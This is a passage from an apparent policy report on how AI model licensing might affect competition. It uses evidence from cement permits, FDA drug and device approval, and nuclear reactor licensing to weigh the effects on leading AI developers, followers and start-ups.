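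The gain also shrinks if customers can buy elsewhere. With a demand elasticity of 4 instead of 1, the price in the example rises by only 17 cents. If customers can switch to a cheap foreign model whose developer has no licence, leading American developers will find it hard to profit from licensing, even if it ruins their domestic competitors.

### The American cement industry after 1990

*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) examines a permit requirement that seems to have kept firms out of the cement industry. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required cement plants to obtain operating permits and report their emissions. New plants also had to pass an environmental certification, which industry sources expected to cost $5 million to $10 million.

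Ryan collected data on American cement plants from 1980 to 1999, along with prices and quantities in each regional market. Cement is expensive to transport, so a plant competes mainly with its neighbours. He built a model in which firms decide whether to enter, expand or close while anticipating what their competitors will do. He described how firms had behaved, then estimated the costs that would have made this behaviour worthwhile, separately for the years before and after 1990.

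The cost of producing cement hardly changed. But the average sunk cost of entry, the money a newcomer must commit and cannot recover, rose 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million. Fifteen plants entered in the years before 1990 and four afterwards.

Ryan simulated how the higher entry cost affected competition in a typical market with two incumbents and two potential entrants. The market spent 40% less time with four active firms, prices rose slightly, and buyers lost about $63 million in present value. The largest incumbent's profits rose by about $33 million, or 6%, though this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of $19 million. The incumbent was better off as long as its own permit cost less than that gain, but an ordinary estimate of compliance costs would have counted it as a loser.

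Firms gained only if they were already in the market. When Ryan simulated a market with no incumbents, profits fell because every firm had to pay the higher cost of entry.

The estimated entry cost rose by about $40 million, several times what certification was expected to cost. The official figures may have left out delays and legal risk. If so, estimating the cost of an AI licence from staff hours alone could also give too low a figure. But something else may have discouraged new plants after 1990, and because the law covered all plants, there was no unregulated group to compare them with.

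AI differs from cement in ways that should weaken the effect. Ryan assumed that demand was not growing, but Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier. A growing market attracts entrants despite the cost. Tariffs also protected American cement producers from imports, but a tariff cannot protect AI developers from a free open-weight model. Ryan did not count the benefits of cleaner air, and the figures above likewise exclude any safety benefits of licensing.

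### Computing power as the larger barrier

Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that the licence can hardly be what keeps an entrant from the frontier, because the computing power already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and by now probably billions. The Future Society put the investment for a model at 10²⁶ operations at about €2 billion, more than two-thirds of it for chips. A $50 million licence would add between 2% and 3%, which would not deter an investor willing to put up several billion dollars. The leaders are also moving further ahead. Anthropic's named computing contracts add up to roughly $800 billion, by Tom's Hardware's count.

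The risk of refusal might deter the investor. If the licensing decision comes after training, the entrant has already paid for the compute. On a $2 billion training run, a 5% chance of a refusal that made the model worthless would mean an expected loss of $100 million, twice the assumed annual cost of the licence. A leader whose model is refused can keep selling its older models, but an entrant may have nothing else to sell.

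The reply also fails for developers that need much less compute. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap. Followers benefit from the efficiency gains that also help them stay under compute thresholds, and the paper adds that each further gain in capability takes a disproportionate amount of compute. It cites DeepSeek's claim that its best-known model cost $294,000 to train, although that figure excludes the cost of the base model it was built on. For a follower that can train so cheaply, a $50 million licence could be the largest expense.

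Academic laboratories and specialised developers, such as a company that trains a model only on proteins, are in the same position. Few of them could pay $50 million. Most would be exempt under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and more would be if there were also a revenue test. But a capability test for biological risks might cover the protein model, and Jayapal's charter would cover every AI company. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that the transparency and copyright provisions of the EU's code of practice apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. A licensing law could similarly require paperwork from small developers and reserve the expensive tests for frontier developers.

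Open-weight developers of any size have less revenue to cover the cost of a licence, because they earn nothing from people who run their models on their own hardware. They also cannot take back a released model or see what those users do with it, so they could not comply with a licence that required monitoring after release.

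## Large and small firms under drug approval

Ryan's study of cement shows how a permit can keep firms out of a market, but cement makers don't race to invent new products as drug companies do. Drug companies have needed government approval to sell each new medicine in the United States since 1938, and in 1962 Congress made that approval much harder to get. Economists have studied the 1962 change closely, partly because they can compare the United States with Britain, which did not go as far until 1971.

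### What changed in 1962

Under the 1938 law, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA did not object within a limited time. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on expensive drugs that did little good. His reforms might have failed without thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in Europe. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, points out that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, although some American doctors had received it for experimental use.

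The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also removed the deadline for FDA review, so a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. Grabowski (1976), in *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, describes how the FDA also gained power over research. Before testing a drug on people, a company had to submit its animal results and a plan for the trials, and the FDA could forbid or halt trials it thought too risky or badly designed.

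The amendments therefore combined something like release approval with an earlier check. That check is only loosely comparable to training approval, because a drug already exists when human trials begin, but a model does not exist before it is trained. The studies also compare a strict licence with a milder one, so they cannot show the effect of licensing an industry for the first time.

### The fall in new drugs

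Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities, or drugs whose active compound had never been marketed before, in the United States each year from 1951 to 1962. The average fell to 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments, Peltzman assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect to sell more. He used data for 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on prescriptions and spending on doctors about two years earlier. That relationship predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than actually appeared, and he attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

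Peltzman then asked whether patients had lost anything of value. Drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had about 8% of prescriptions in their categories one year after launch and the same share four years after. If doctors had been prescribing useless drugs, that share should have fallen as they gained experience. He estimated the waste on ineffective drugs at $0.4 million in the first year, against benefits of about $43 million. He also estimated that the amendments cost consumers a net $330 million to $400 million a year, though he did not count any gains in safety.

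The benefit estimate depends on how well doctors judge drugs. A bigger problem is that the estimate of the fall in new drugs rests on 15 yearly observations and attributes to the law any decline after 1962 that had other causes. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model accounts for that drop, but a model fitted to so few observations could easily match the past and still forecast badly.

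He also found that companies shifted their new drugs towards larger markets. The average category that gained an important new drug accounted for 1.8% of all prescriptions before 1962 and 3.5% afterwards. One would expect this if approval had a large fixed cost, since a company would need more sales to recover it.

### Britain as a comparison

In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas used Britain as a comparison to separate the effect of the amendments from other causes. Like the United States, Britain had a strong drug industry and high medical standards. It introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof that a drug worked until 1971. If researchers were running out of promising ideas, or thalidomide had made everyone more cautious, British companies should have suffered too.

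Grabowski and colleagues measured research productivity as the number of new drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced for every million dollars (in 1963 prices) it had spent on research about five years earlier.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, which suggests that the amendments roughly doubled the cost of a new American drug. Grabowski and colleagues got similar results with a statistical model. They assumed that without the amendments, American productivity would have declined as fast as British productivity, by about 15% a year. They attributed the rest of the American decline to the amendments, and estimated that these raised the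 cost per new drug by a factor of 2.3. Other versions of the model gave factors as low as 1.8.

The last row of the table gives some further support. After Britain began requiring proof that drugs worked, its productivity fell by more than half, while American productivity fell by about a quarter.

Britain is an imperfect comparison. British companies that sold drugs in America had to meet American rules, and Britain had tightened its own rules a little in 1963. Both would have lowered British productivity, so Grabowski and colleagues argue that their method underestimates the effect of the amendments. A more serious weakness is that they had British figures for only two years before 1962. If those years were unusual in either country, the estimate could be too high or too low.

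### Who stopped producing new drugs

The number of companies introducing new drugs also fell. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* ("ethical" means sold on prescription), Grabowski and Vernon (1977) counted the companies with at least one new drug in each five-year period. They also added up what the new drugs earned in their first three years and calculated the four largest companies' share. Multiplying those shares by the totals gives the last two columns below.

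| Period | New drugs | Companies with a new drug | New-drug sales, four largest | New-drug sales, all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–61 | 233 | 51 | $293m | $927m |
| 1962–66 | 93 | 34 | $185m | $554m |
| 1967–71 | 76 | 23 | $354m | $373m |

The four largest companies lost more than a third of their new-drug sales just after the amendments, but by 1967–71 they had more than made up the loss. Other companies' new-drug sales had fallen by 60%. The four companies' share of total drug sales, including older drugs, hardly changed over the whole period.

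These figures show that the largest companies recovered commercially, but they do not show that the companies' research recovered. A new drug may sell better simply because fewer competing drugs have come out.

### Productivity and profit at the largest firms

Lacy Glenn Thomas, who had worked on the British comparison, later estimated these two effects separately. *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) examines how FDA regulation affected companies of different sizes, measured by their research spending. Thomas again used British productivity to account for causes other than American regulation. He used maximum quasi-likelihood, a statistical technique that requires assumptions about the average and spread of the results but not about their full distribution.

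Thomas found that regulation had severely reduced research productivity at smaller American companies and moderately reduced it at the largest ones. The largest companies also gained sales because they faced less competition, and those sales were worth more to them than the lost productivity. He concluded that they had apparently benefited from regulation.

A company can become less productive at research and still earn more if its sales per drug rise enough. If it spends the same on research but develops a fraction d fewer drugs, its sales per drug must rise by d/(1 − d) for it to earn as much from new drugs as before. A large company that loses 20% of its productivity needs a 25% rise, which is plausible if many competitors have dropped out. A small company that loses 80% needs each drug to sell five times as well. The large company may also sell more of its older drugs, while a new company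 has none.

These percentages are invented, but they show why a leader's profits are a poor guide to its progress. The large company in the example earns as much as before but produces a fifth fewer drugs. To restore its output, it would have to spend 25% more on research. It might do so if higher profits made research more attractive, but it might also keep the money. Similarly, a leading AI developer could make more money under a licence and still advance more slowly than it would have without one.

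Thomas's result covers only the largest companies. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the pre-tax return on drug research fell from 22.8% in the early 1960s to 6.6% for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972. If both findings are right, the largest companies did well partly because their smaller competitors did so badly.

One likely reason small companies suffered more is the cost per new drug, which rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million between 1962 and 1972, by an estimate that Grabowski and colleagues cite. Another is the risk of failure. In the 1950s about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market, but after 1962 fewer than one in ten did. If each drug's chances are independent, a company testing three drugs would have had a 70% chance of at least one success at the old rate, but only 27% at a rate of one in ten. A company testing thirty would still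 have had a 96% chance at that lower rate.

The largest companies could also do more of their early testing abroad. The FDA was unwilling to accept foreign trials, but most drugs failed, so a multinational could find the failures overseas and repeat only the successful trials in America. Fifteen large companies ran virtually all their first human tests in the United States before 1966, but only about half of those tests by 1974. Grabowski and Vernon note that a company with no foreign operations could license its drug to a foreign partner instead, but finding one and sharing the necessary information would be expensive.

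### Were there fewer good drugs to find?

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, blamed the decline in new drugs on a shortage of research opportunities. He argued that the discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s had used up the existing ideas, and that further progress would have to wait for new basic science. He pointed out that new drugs had also become rarer in England, France and West Germany.

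A worldwide shortage of ideas does not fully explain the decline in American productivity, which fell twice as far as British productivity. According to the foreword to Grabowski's book, the United States introduced a little under half as many new drugs as the whole world before 1962, and only a little over a fifth as many in the following decade.

But Schmidt was probably right about much of the decline. Britain's productivity still fell threefold, and Grabowski and colleagues attribute only a little more than a third of the rise in American costs to the amendments. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, report that the average cost of an approved drug, including failures and the cost of capital, rose from $138 million in the 1970s to at least $1.2 billion in the 2000s. The explicit rules changed little in that time. Danzon and Keuffel have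 little doubt that regulation raised costs, but say its share of the increase is uncertain.

A shortage of ideas could also explain part of the gap between large and small companies. If the easy discoveries had already been made and the remaining ones needed large laboratories, small companies would have fallen behind under any rules. Thomas's comparison with Britain controls for this only if company size mattered for discovery in the same way there.

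The FDA had earlier argued that the country was losing only unimportant drugs. If so, new drugs' share of total sales should have fallen much less than their number. It fell slightly more, from 20% to 5.5%, while the number fell by about two-thirds. Peltzman also found that experts rated fewer than 10% of new drugs ineffective both before and after 1962. Sales are an imperfect measure of medical value, since they depend on advertising and understate the value of drugs for rare diseases. Still, the drop was so large that the lost drugs probably included some important ones.

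### Small firms in the drug industry today

Thousands of small companies, many of them in biotechnology, entered the drug industry over the two decades before Danzon and Keuffel wrote. This suggests that approval did not continue to do as much damage to small companies as Thomas found, since that much damage should have left few of them.

Many small drug companies never take a drug to market themselves. They discover it and perhaps run the first trials, then sell it or find a large partner to pay for the later trials and apply for approval. The small company therefore doesn't need enough money for the whole process, or enough drugs in development to survive repeated failures. Patents make such sales easier because the company can show a buyer its compound without giving up the right to it.

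The FDA's fees are a small part of the cost of a new drug. An application with new clinical data cost $1,958,800 in fiscal 2013, less than 0.2% of Danzon and Keuffel's figure for the average drug. By law, a company with fewer than 500 employees and no approved drug on the market can have the fee for its first application waived. The waiver helps a company short of cash but doesn't reduce the cost of its trials. The fees have also helped companies of all sizes by paying for more reviewers, which made reviews faster.

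Shorter reviews may encourage research as well. *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (2019), a Mercatus Center working paper, looks at drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 and finds that an extra three months of review in a medical category was associated with one fewer drug in development. The link may not be causal, because some diseases may be harder to treat, and their treatments harder to review.

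Congress has also tried to offset the fixed costs directly. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies that developed drugs for rare diseases seven years of market exclusivity and a 50% tax credit for clinical testing. Congress cut the credit to 25% from 2018. By 1998 there were more than five times as many of these drugs as in 1979, while the number of other drugs had less than doubled. Danzon and Keuffel warn that some of the rare-disease drugs are widely used drugs with an extra approval for a rare condition. An AI licensing law could similarly subsidise testing for specialised models with few customers.

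Makers of generic drugs, who copy existing medicines, are in some ways the closest equivalent to followers in AI. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2022) finds that after the United States eased regulation of generics in 2017, many more makers entered the market and prices fell. He estimates that the added competition discourages the development of new drugs, but that consumers gain on balance. By the same reasoning, an AI licence that held back followers might give leaders more reason to invest but leave their customers worse off.

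### How much of this applies to AI

Most proposals for AI licences would require developers to show that a model is safe, not that it is useful. In that respect they are closer to the 1938 drug law than to the 1962 amendments, which added a requirement to show that a drug works. Companies already needed safety approval at the end of the 1950s, when they were introducing more than 50 new drugs a year, so approval in advance need not stop an industry from innovating. How well a proposal compares with the FDA therefore depends on what the applicant has to prove and whether the regulator has a deadline.

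Testing an AI model is also much cheaper than testing a drug, at least for now. The Future Society put the total cost of compliance for the largest model it considered at 0.07% of the investment. New drugs take eight to twelve years to develop, and human trials account for much of the time and expense. If a model turns out to be harmful, its developer can often retrain it and submit it again, whereas a drug company can do little to fix a harmful drug. Small AI developers would therefore probably lose much less from testing requirements than small drug companies did after 1962.

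That would change if the regulator asked for evidence that current tests cannot provide. To show that a model remains safe after months of use by thousands of people, a developer might need something more like a clinical trial. The delay could also be more damaging than in medicine. Since 1984, drug companies have been able to recover up to five years of patent life lost to trials and review, but an AI developer has no way to recover the months in which its model was ahead of the competition.

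Whether small AI developers could rely on larger partners, as biotechnology companies do, depends on when they need the licence. If approval were needed only for release, a start-up could train a model without permission and sell it to a licensed company, which would then apply to release it. The law would have to allow the sale, since it gives the buyer access to the model. In the 1960s and 1970s, British drug companies often made similar arrangements, giving American companies the rights to develop and market their drugs in the United States.

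Training approval would largely close off this route. A start-up with a new training method would have only the method to sell, not a finished model. It would have to explain the method to convince a buyer, who might then use it without paying unless a patent or contract prevented this. The start-up could sell itself to a licensed company instead, but with only two or three possible buyers it might not get a good price. Its method might still help advance the frontier as part of a leader's next model, but the market would have one fewer potential competitor.

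## Who waits longer, first applicants or later ones

Two firms of the same size can wait very different times for a licence if one applies before the other. The first company to submit a new kind of product may get a quick answer because people have been waiting for the product, or a slow one because nobody at the agency knows how to judge it. The first-applicant delay is the extra time the first product of a new kind spends in review compared with later ones.

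In AI, the first applicant with a new capability would usually be a leading developer. A licence would therefore slow leaders more than followers if first applicants wait longer, and add to the leaders' advantage if they wait less. Thomas's findings on large and small drug companies do not settle whether first applicants wait longer, because a small company can also be first. First applicants to the FDA have done better with drugs than with medical devices.

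### Why the first drug for a disease moves faster

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, argues that even a regulator with no favourites would approve the first treatment for a disease faster than later ones. The regulator in his model wants to protect its reputation for keeping people safe and cannot easily take back an approval. Waiting gives it more evidence, so it keeps reviewing until the benefit of approval exceeds both the likely damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

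The evidence in the model is a running total of the harm seen in trials, X(t) = μt + σz(t). Here μ is the product's true rate of harm, σ measures how noisy the trials are, and z(t) is a random term with mean zero and variance t. Dividing the total by t gives an estimate of μ with standard error σ/√t. If the trials are twice as noisy, the regulator needs four times as long to reach the same precision.

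A regulator benefits most from approving a drug when patients have no other treatment, because that is when they press hardest for one. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of the AIDS drug AZT. After the FDA approved AZT in 1987, fundraising and political pressure for AIDS drugs waned. The FDA then took longer to approve later AIDS drugs, at least until 1992, although they were arguably better in many respects.

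In *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues (2010) tested the theory on 1,080 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. They compared review times with the order in which drugs for each disease entered. Later entrants tended to wait longer, with a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of entry order associated with 3.6 more months of expected review. The pattern depended heavily on the disease but not on the company, which suggests that the FDA was responding to patients rather than doing favours for drug makers.

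Companies the FDA knew well also got faster answers. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues studied drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000, including some that never won approval. A company with about six more past submissions than another could expect approval about three months sooner. In the simpler versions of their analysis, familiarity accounted for nearly a third of the large companies' advantage. The researchers found no consistent sign that political clout mattered. In Carpenter's model, familiarity can help even a company with a slightly worse safety record than average, because officials are less uncertain about it.

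### The longer wait for new kinds of device

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found the opposite for high-risk medical devices such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves. The first device of a new type spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in review than the next one.

An earlier version, in Stern's dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), describes the data in detail. The data cover 847 approved devices that companies submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2007. They fall into 249 product codes, the FDA's narrow categories for devices. Stern compared the devices with drugs from the same years.

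| | New drugs | High-risk devices |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 693 | 847 |
| Average review | 23.5 months | 18.1 months |
| Average review, first of its kind | 19.3 months | 21.5 months |
| Change in review time for each later place in the order | about +2% | about −1% |
| Share with priority review | 44% | 10% |

The advantage of being the first drug rather than the second may be small. Stern puts it at just over a week, although the 3.6-month estimate seems to imply more.

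The 7.2-month delay for devices comes from comparing the first device in each product code with the first one submitted after the FDA approved that pioneer. Stern controlled for medical specialty, year, priority status and the company's experience. Only the pioneer had a statistically clear delay, and the second, third and fourth applicants did not wait measurably longer than those that followed.

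A pioneer normally had the market to itself for 3.8 years, so the delay equaled about 16% of its head start. Stern also estimated the cost of having money tied up for that long. Bringing a high-risk device to market cost about $94 million, and at a discount rate of 11.5% a year, the delay added at least $6.7 million, or about 7%. This estimate assumes the whole $94 million had already been spent when the delay began, but it leaves out lost sales, which Stern put at about 8% of a device's lifetime revenue.

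Among makers of heart devices, small private firms without a large parent company made up a smaller share of pioneers (7% to 17%, depending on the definition) than of later entrants (14% to 23%). The difference is only weakly significant. It fits the idea that firms short of money avoid going first, but Stern could observe only devices that won approval, so the data may leave out small pioneers that applied and gave up.

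### New technology or a new category

Officials might take longer over technology they have never seen. To test this, Stern grouped heart devices by what they do. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some new designs into separate product codes, including defibrillators with two electrodes in the heart instead of one. The first device in such a code counted as new, although officials already understood the technology.

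Being first in a product code still added five to seven months, while being the first device with a given function added nothing measurable. But Stern studied only eight functions, so at most eight devices could have been the first with theirs. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a delay of several months from new technology. Her evidence that a new category brings delay is therefore stronger than her evidence that new technology does not.

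Stern argues that first applicants wait longer because neither the company nor the FDA knows what an application in a new category should contain. Drug companies normally run three standard phases of trials, but device trials vary much more. In 2002 Acorn Cardiovascular thought it was close to approval for a device that helps shrink enlarged hearts, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

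### What published guidelines change

The FDA can reduce this uncertainty by publishing guidance on how it will judge a type of device, but it has often done so late. In 2002, companies began applying to sell drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug. The FDA published guidance in 2008, after five applications and four approvals.

Stern studied four such documents, covering nine product codes. For drug-eluting stents, the average review time fell from 15.4 months before the guidance to 8.8 months after it, and it also fell for the other three groups. Reviews shortened by 6.1 months, or 41%, relative to similar heart devices that had no guidance.

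The true effect may well be smaller. Only 15 of the devices came after the guidance, and the FDA chose which types to cover. The agency was also getting faster in general. It later testified that its average time to decide on a high-risk device fell from 427 days in fiscal 2009 to 276 in 2015. Stern adjusted for the year of submission, which should remove part of that trend's effect.

Missing applications may be a bigger problem. Stern ended her main sample in 2007 because recent data would contain only the fastest approvals. The guidance dates from 2008 to 2010, so this comparison had to use recent applications, and any still pending would be missing. Half the estimated effect would still cut reviews by about three months.

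Companies may have an interest in letting a rival go first. Another study in Stern's dissertation examined how outside experts voted on FDA advisory committees. Experts with financial ties to industry were about 18% more likely to support a new device, mainly because they voted for devices made by competitors of the companies they had ties to. They may have been trying to ease approval of later products from the companies they had ties to. The evidence is preliminary, and such experts may just be more optimistic about medical technology. An AI authority that borrowed reviewers from the industry would face a similar conflict of interest.

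### Lighter review for familiar devices

Besides issuing guidance on how to pass a review, the FDA can make the review less demanding once it understands the risks. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when it did this for established types of device. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, and taking one through the process costs an average of $75 million. Most Class II devices only have to be shown to be similar to something already on the market, at an average cost of $24 million. Class I devices generally need little more than registration of the factory.

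Rogers compared the reclassified device types with similar ones that the FDA left alone or reclassified later. After a move from Class III to Class II, entry by firms that had never submitted a device rose 600%, and entry by firms already making other devices rose fivefold. After a move from Class II to Class I, entry by new firms rose 72%, while entry by established firms did not change.

The exact percentages are not very reliable. An earlier version, Rogers (2023), had a tenfold increase in new firms after the first kind of change and a 200% increase after the second. In both versions, though, demanding review held back newcomers and established firms, while the milder Class II review held back only newcomers. Serious injuries and other adverse events did not rise significantly after either change, and they fell after the move to Class I, perhaps because manufacturers lost some legal protection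 against lawsuits.

These results apply to established products, so they are weak evidence about the first device of a new kind. They are more relevant to AI followers, whose models often have abilities that the authority has already examined in a leader's model. If the authority lightened its review of those abilities, more followers and entrants would probably apply. But it would have to act quickly. The FDA took nearly a decade to reclassify contact lenses, largely because it relied on manufacturers' proprietary data.

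### How long an AI leader would wait

Several features of frontier AI would probably make the leader wait longest:

- **No accepted tests.** An authority without agreed tests would have to work out with the first applicant what counts as evidence of safety. In Carpenter's model, noisy tests lengthen the review further.
- **New capabilities.** A new ability would cause the most delay if it put the model in a category without standards. If the authority created a new category for every generation of models, the leader would be a first applicant each time.
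- **Political attention.** Patients with no treatment press the FDA to hurry. AI customers can usually keep using an older model while they wait, and news that a model can break into computer systems would make officials more cautious.

Other features would favour the leader. It would submit more models than anyone else, and its staff would get to know the officials, while an entrant would have no record with them.

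The authority might also give priority to important products. Since 2012 the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy programme has offered advice from senior officials to companies developing drugs for serious conditions, if the drugs show early signs of being much better than existing treatments. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) cites a study in which the programme brought drugs to market sooner while maintaining safety standards. An AI authority could do the same for a model that finds security flaws so that software companies can fix them, and the leading developer would often have the best such model.

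In its first years, an AI licence would probably follow the device pattern, with first applicants waiting longer, because the authority would lack standards and no organised group would want approval as badly as AIDS patients did. Later, as the authority settled its tests and got to know the leading developers, their reviews would get shorter. The time they saved by being familiar might then outweigh the delay from going first.

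The 7.2-month figure does not apply to AI, because AI reviews are likely to be much shorter than device reviews. A first applicant that waited 34% longer than the 30 days in Hassabis's proposal would lose about ten days. But AI leads are also short. For a developer six months ahead of its nearest competitor, a one-month delay would use up about the same share of its lead as 7.2 months did for a device pioneer. The wait might also slow the leader's next model, depending on what the leader can do with the finished one in the meantime.

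Open-weight developers could wait longer than this comparison suggests, even if they are followers. Carpenter's regulator is cautious because it cannot easily reverse an approval, and no authority can recall published weights. An AI authority would therefore have more reason to keep looking for problems in an open-weight model, even if its abilities were already familiar.

### Who benefits from published tests

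Who benefits from published tests depends largely on when the authority publishes them. If it waits until it has approved the first model, as the FDA did with drug-eluting stents, the leader goes through review while the standards are still being worked out, and followers get a shorter review. If it publishes them before anyone applies, the leader gains the most, because it no longer has to wait while officials decide what to ask. Followers lose the advantage of a shorter review than the leader's, but their reviews are no slower than before.

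Stern suggests that companies work with the FDA on standards early in development, before they formally apply. The same approach in AI would suit leading developers, who would be the first to have models worth discussing and might get tests that fit their own methods. A follower with a similar model could reuse much of that work, as a nuclear company can refer to a reactor design that the regulator has already reviewed.

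Followers can do little to prepare for a classified benchmark, though keeping it secret also makes it harder for developers to train a model just to pass. The authority could publish the kinds of evidence it expects and keep the test questions secret.

Published tests would help a start-up with a new training method much less if they were designed for models trained in the usual way. The authority might have to devise new tests for the start-up's model, in which case the start-up would face the same delay as a first applicant, even if its model was no more capable than those already on sale.

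## Established vendors and newcomers in nuclear licensing

American nuclear licensing is one of the closest existing parallels to training approval, since a company needs permission to build a reactor as well as to run it. A company with an unfamiliar reactor design has the same problem as a start-up with a new training method, because the regulator first has to work out how to judge it.

### Permits, licences and hourly fees

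The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes its two main licensing routes. On the older route, a company needs a construction permit to build a reactor and then an operating licence to run it. It could spend billions on a plant and then be refused permission to use it. NEI, the industry's trade association, says this worry led to the combined licence, which the NRC introduced in 1989. A combined licence allows a company to build a plant, and to run it if the finished plant passes the inspections and tests listed in the licence.

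A vendor (a company that designs and sells reactors) can also ask the NRC to certify a standard design before anyone has chosen a site. The certification lasts 15 years. If a utility cites it when applying for a combined licence, the NRC does not reopen the questions it settled during certification. An early site permit does the same for questions about the location.

The NRC bills applicants for every hour its staff spend on an application, starting when the two sides first discuss technical matters. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the rate at $337 an hour, or $154 for applicants with advanced reactors. It also caps total fees for applications accepted from October 2026. The last column below is the difference between each pair of caps divided by the difference between the two hourly rates.

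| Application | Cap, standard rate | Cap, advanced reactors | Staff hours implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design certification, new design | $33.6m | $17.0m | 90,700 |
| Combined licence, nothing approved beforehand | $30.1m | $14.6m | 85,000 |
| Combined licence, certified design | $21.0m | $10.4m | 58,000 |
| Combined licence, certified design and approved site | $15.0m | $7.7m | 40,000 |
| Construction permit | $18.3m | $10.0m | 45,500 |
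| Operating licence | $21.7m | $10.7m | 60,000 |

At the standard rate, certifying a design costs up to $33.6 million and saves about $9.1 million on each plant that uses it. On fees alone, a vendor's customers must build four plants before certification pays for itself, or five at the advanced rate. A newcomer looking for its first customer cannot plan on that many plants, as an established vendor with several interested utilities can.

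### Four vendors in a licensed market

Congress required licenses for commercial reactors in 1954, when the industry had barely begun. General Electric and Westinghouse took the lead. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey at a fixed price low enough to compete with coal, and Westinghouse made similar offers. Both companies lost money on these contracts but won many orders. Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, which already made boilers for power stations, followed them into the market for large reactors in the mid-1960s. General Atomic tried to enter with reactors cooled by gas instead of water, but its customers cancelled their orders for the large ones in the 1970s.

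Licensing did not keep competitors out while utilities were buying reactors. But the followers were big industrial firms that already sold equipment to the same customers, so their success does not show that a start-up could have entered the market. They also never caught up with General Electric and Westinghouse, which had supplied 83 of the 104 reactors operating in the United States in 2010. Combustion Engineering had supplied 14 and Babcock & Wilcox seven.

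Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and from 1979 they placed no new orders for almost thirty years. According to an older NRC brochure, about 100 plants started the licensing process without completing it, compared with 126 that had gone into operation.

The followers, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, left the market first. Babcock & Wilcox stopped selling large reactors, and Combustion Engineering's reactor business became part of Westinghouse in 2000. General Electric merged its reactor business with Hitachi's in 2007. Westinghouse changed hands several times and filed for bankruptcy in 2017.

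### How much of the collapse licensing explains

Licensing did become more demanding in these years. A 1971 court ruling forced regulators to review environmental effects more thoroughly, and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC required changes to plants already under construction.

Utilities finished few of the reactors they ordered in the five years before the Three Mile Island accident. After the 1973 oil crisis, electricity demand grew much more slowly than they had planned for. They also cancelled coal plants, which needed no nuclear licence.

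Interest rates were high in the early 1980s, so a regulator that added years to construction raised a plant's cost far more than it would have when rates were low. This makes the effects of regulation and finance hard to separate. If a builder spends at a steady rate for T years and borrows at an interest rate r, the finished plant costs (eʳᵀ − 1)/(rT) times its cost without interest. At a rate of 5%, interest adds about 17% to the cost of a plant that takes six years to build. Doubling either the construction time or the interest rate raises that to 37%, and doubling both raises it to 93%.

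Studies of construction costs also suggest that regulation was only part of the reason American nuclear plants became more expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the increase by component. More than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers, rather than from the reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Regulation may still account for some of the soft costs, because inspections and paperwork take up supervisors' time.

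*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries. In several of them, costs rose much less than in the United States, and in some periods they fell. Those countries regulated reactors too, so a licence requirement does not by itself make costs rise sharply. The comparison does not show whether American costs rose because of how the United States regulated reactors or how its companies built them.

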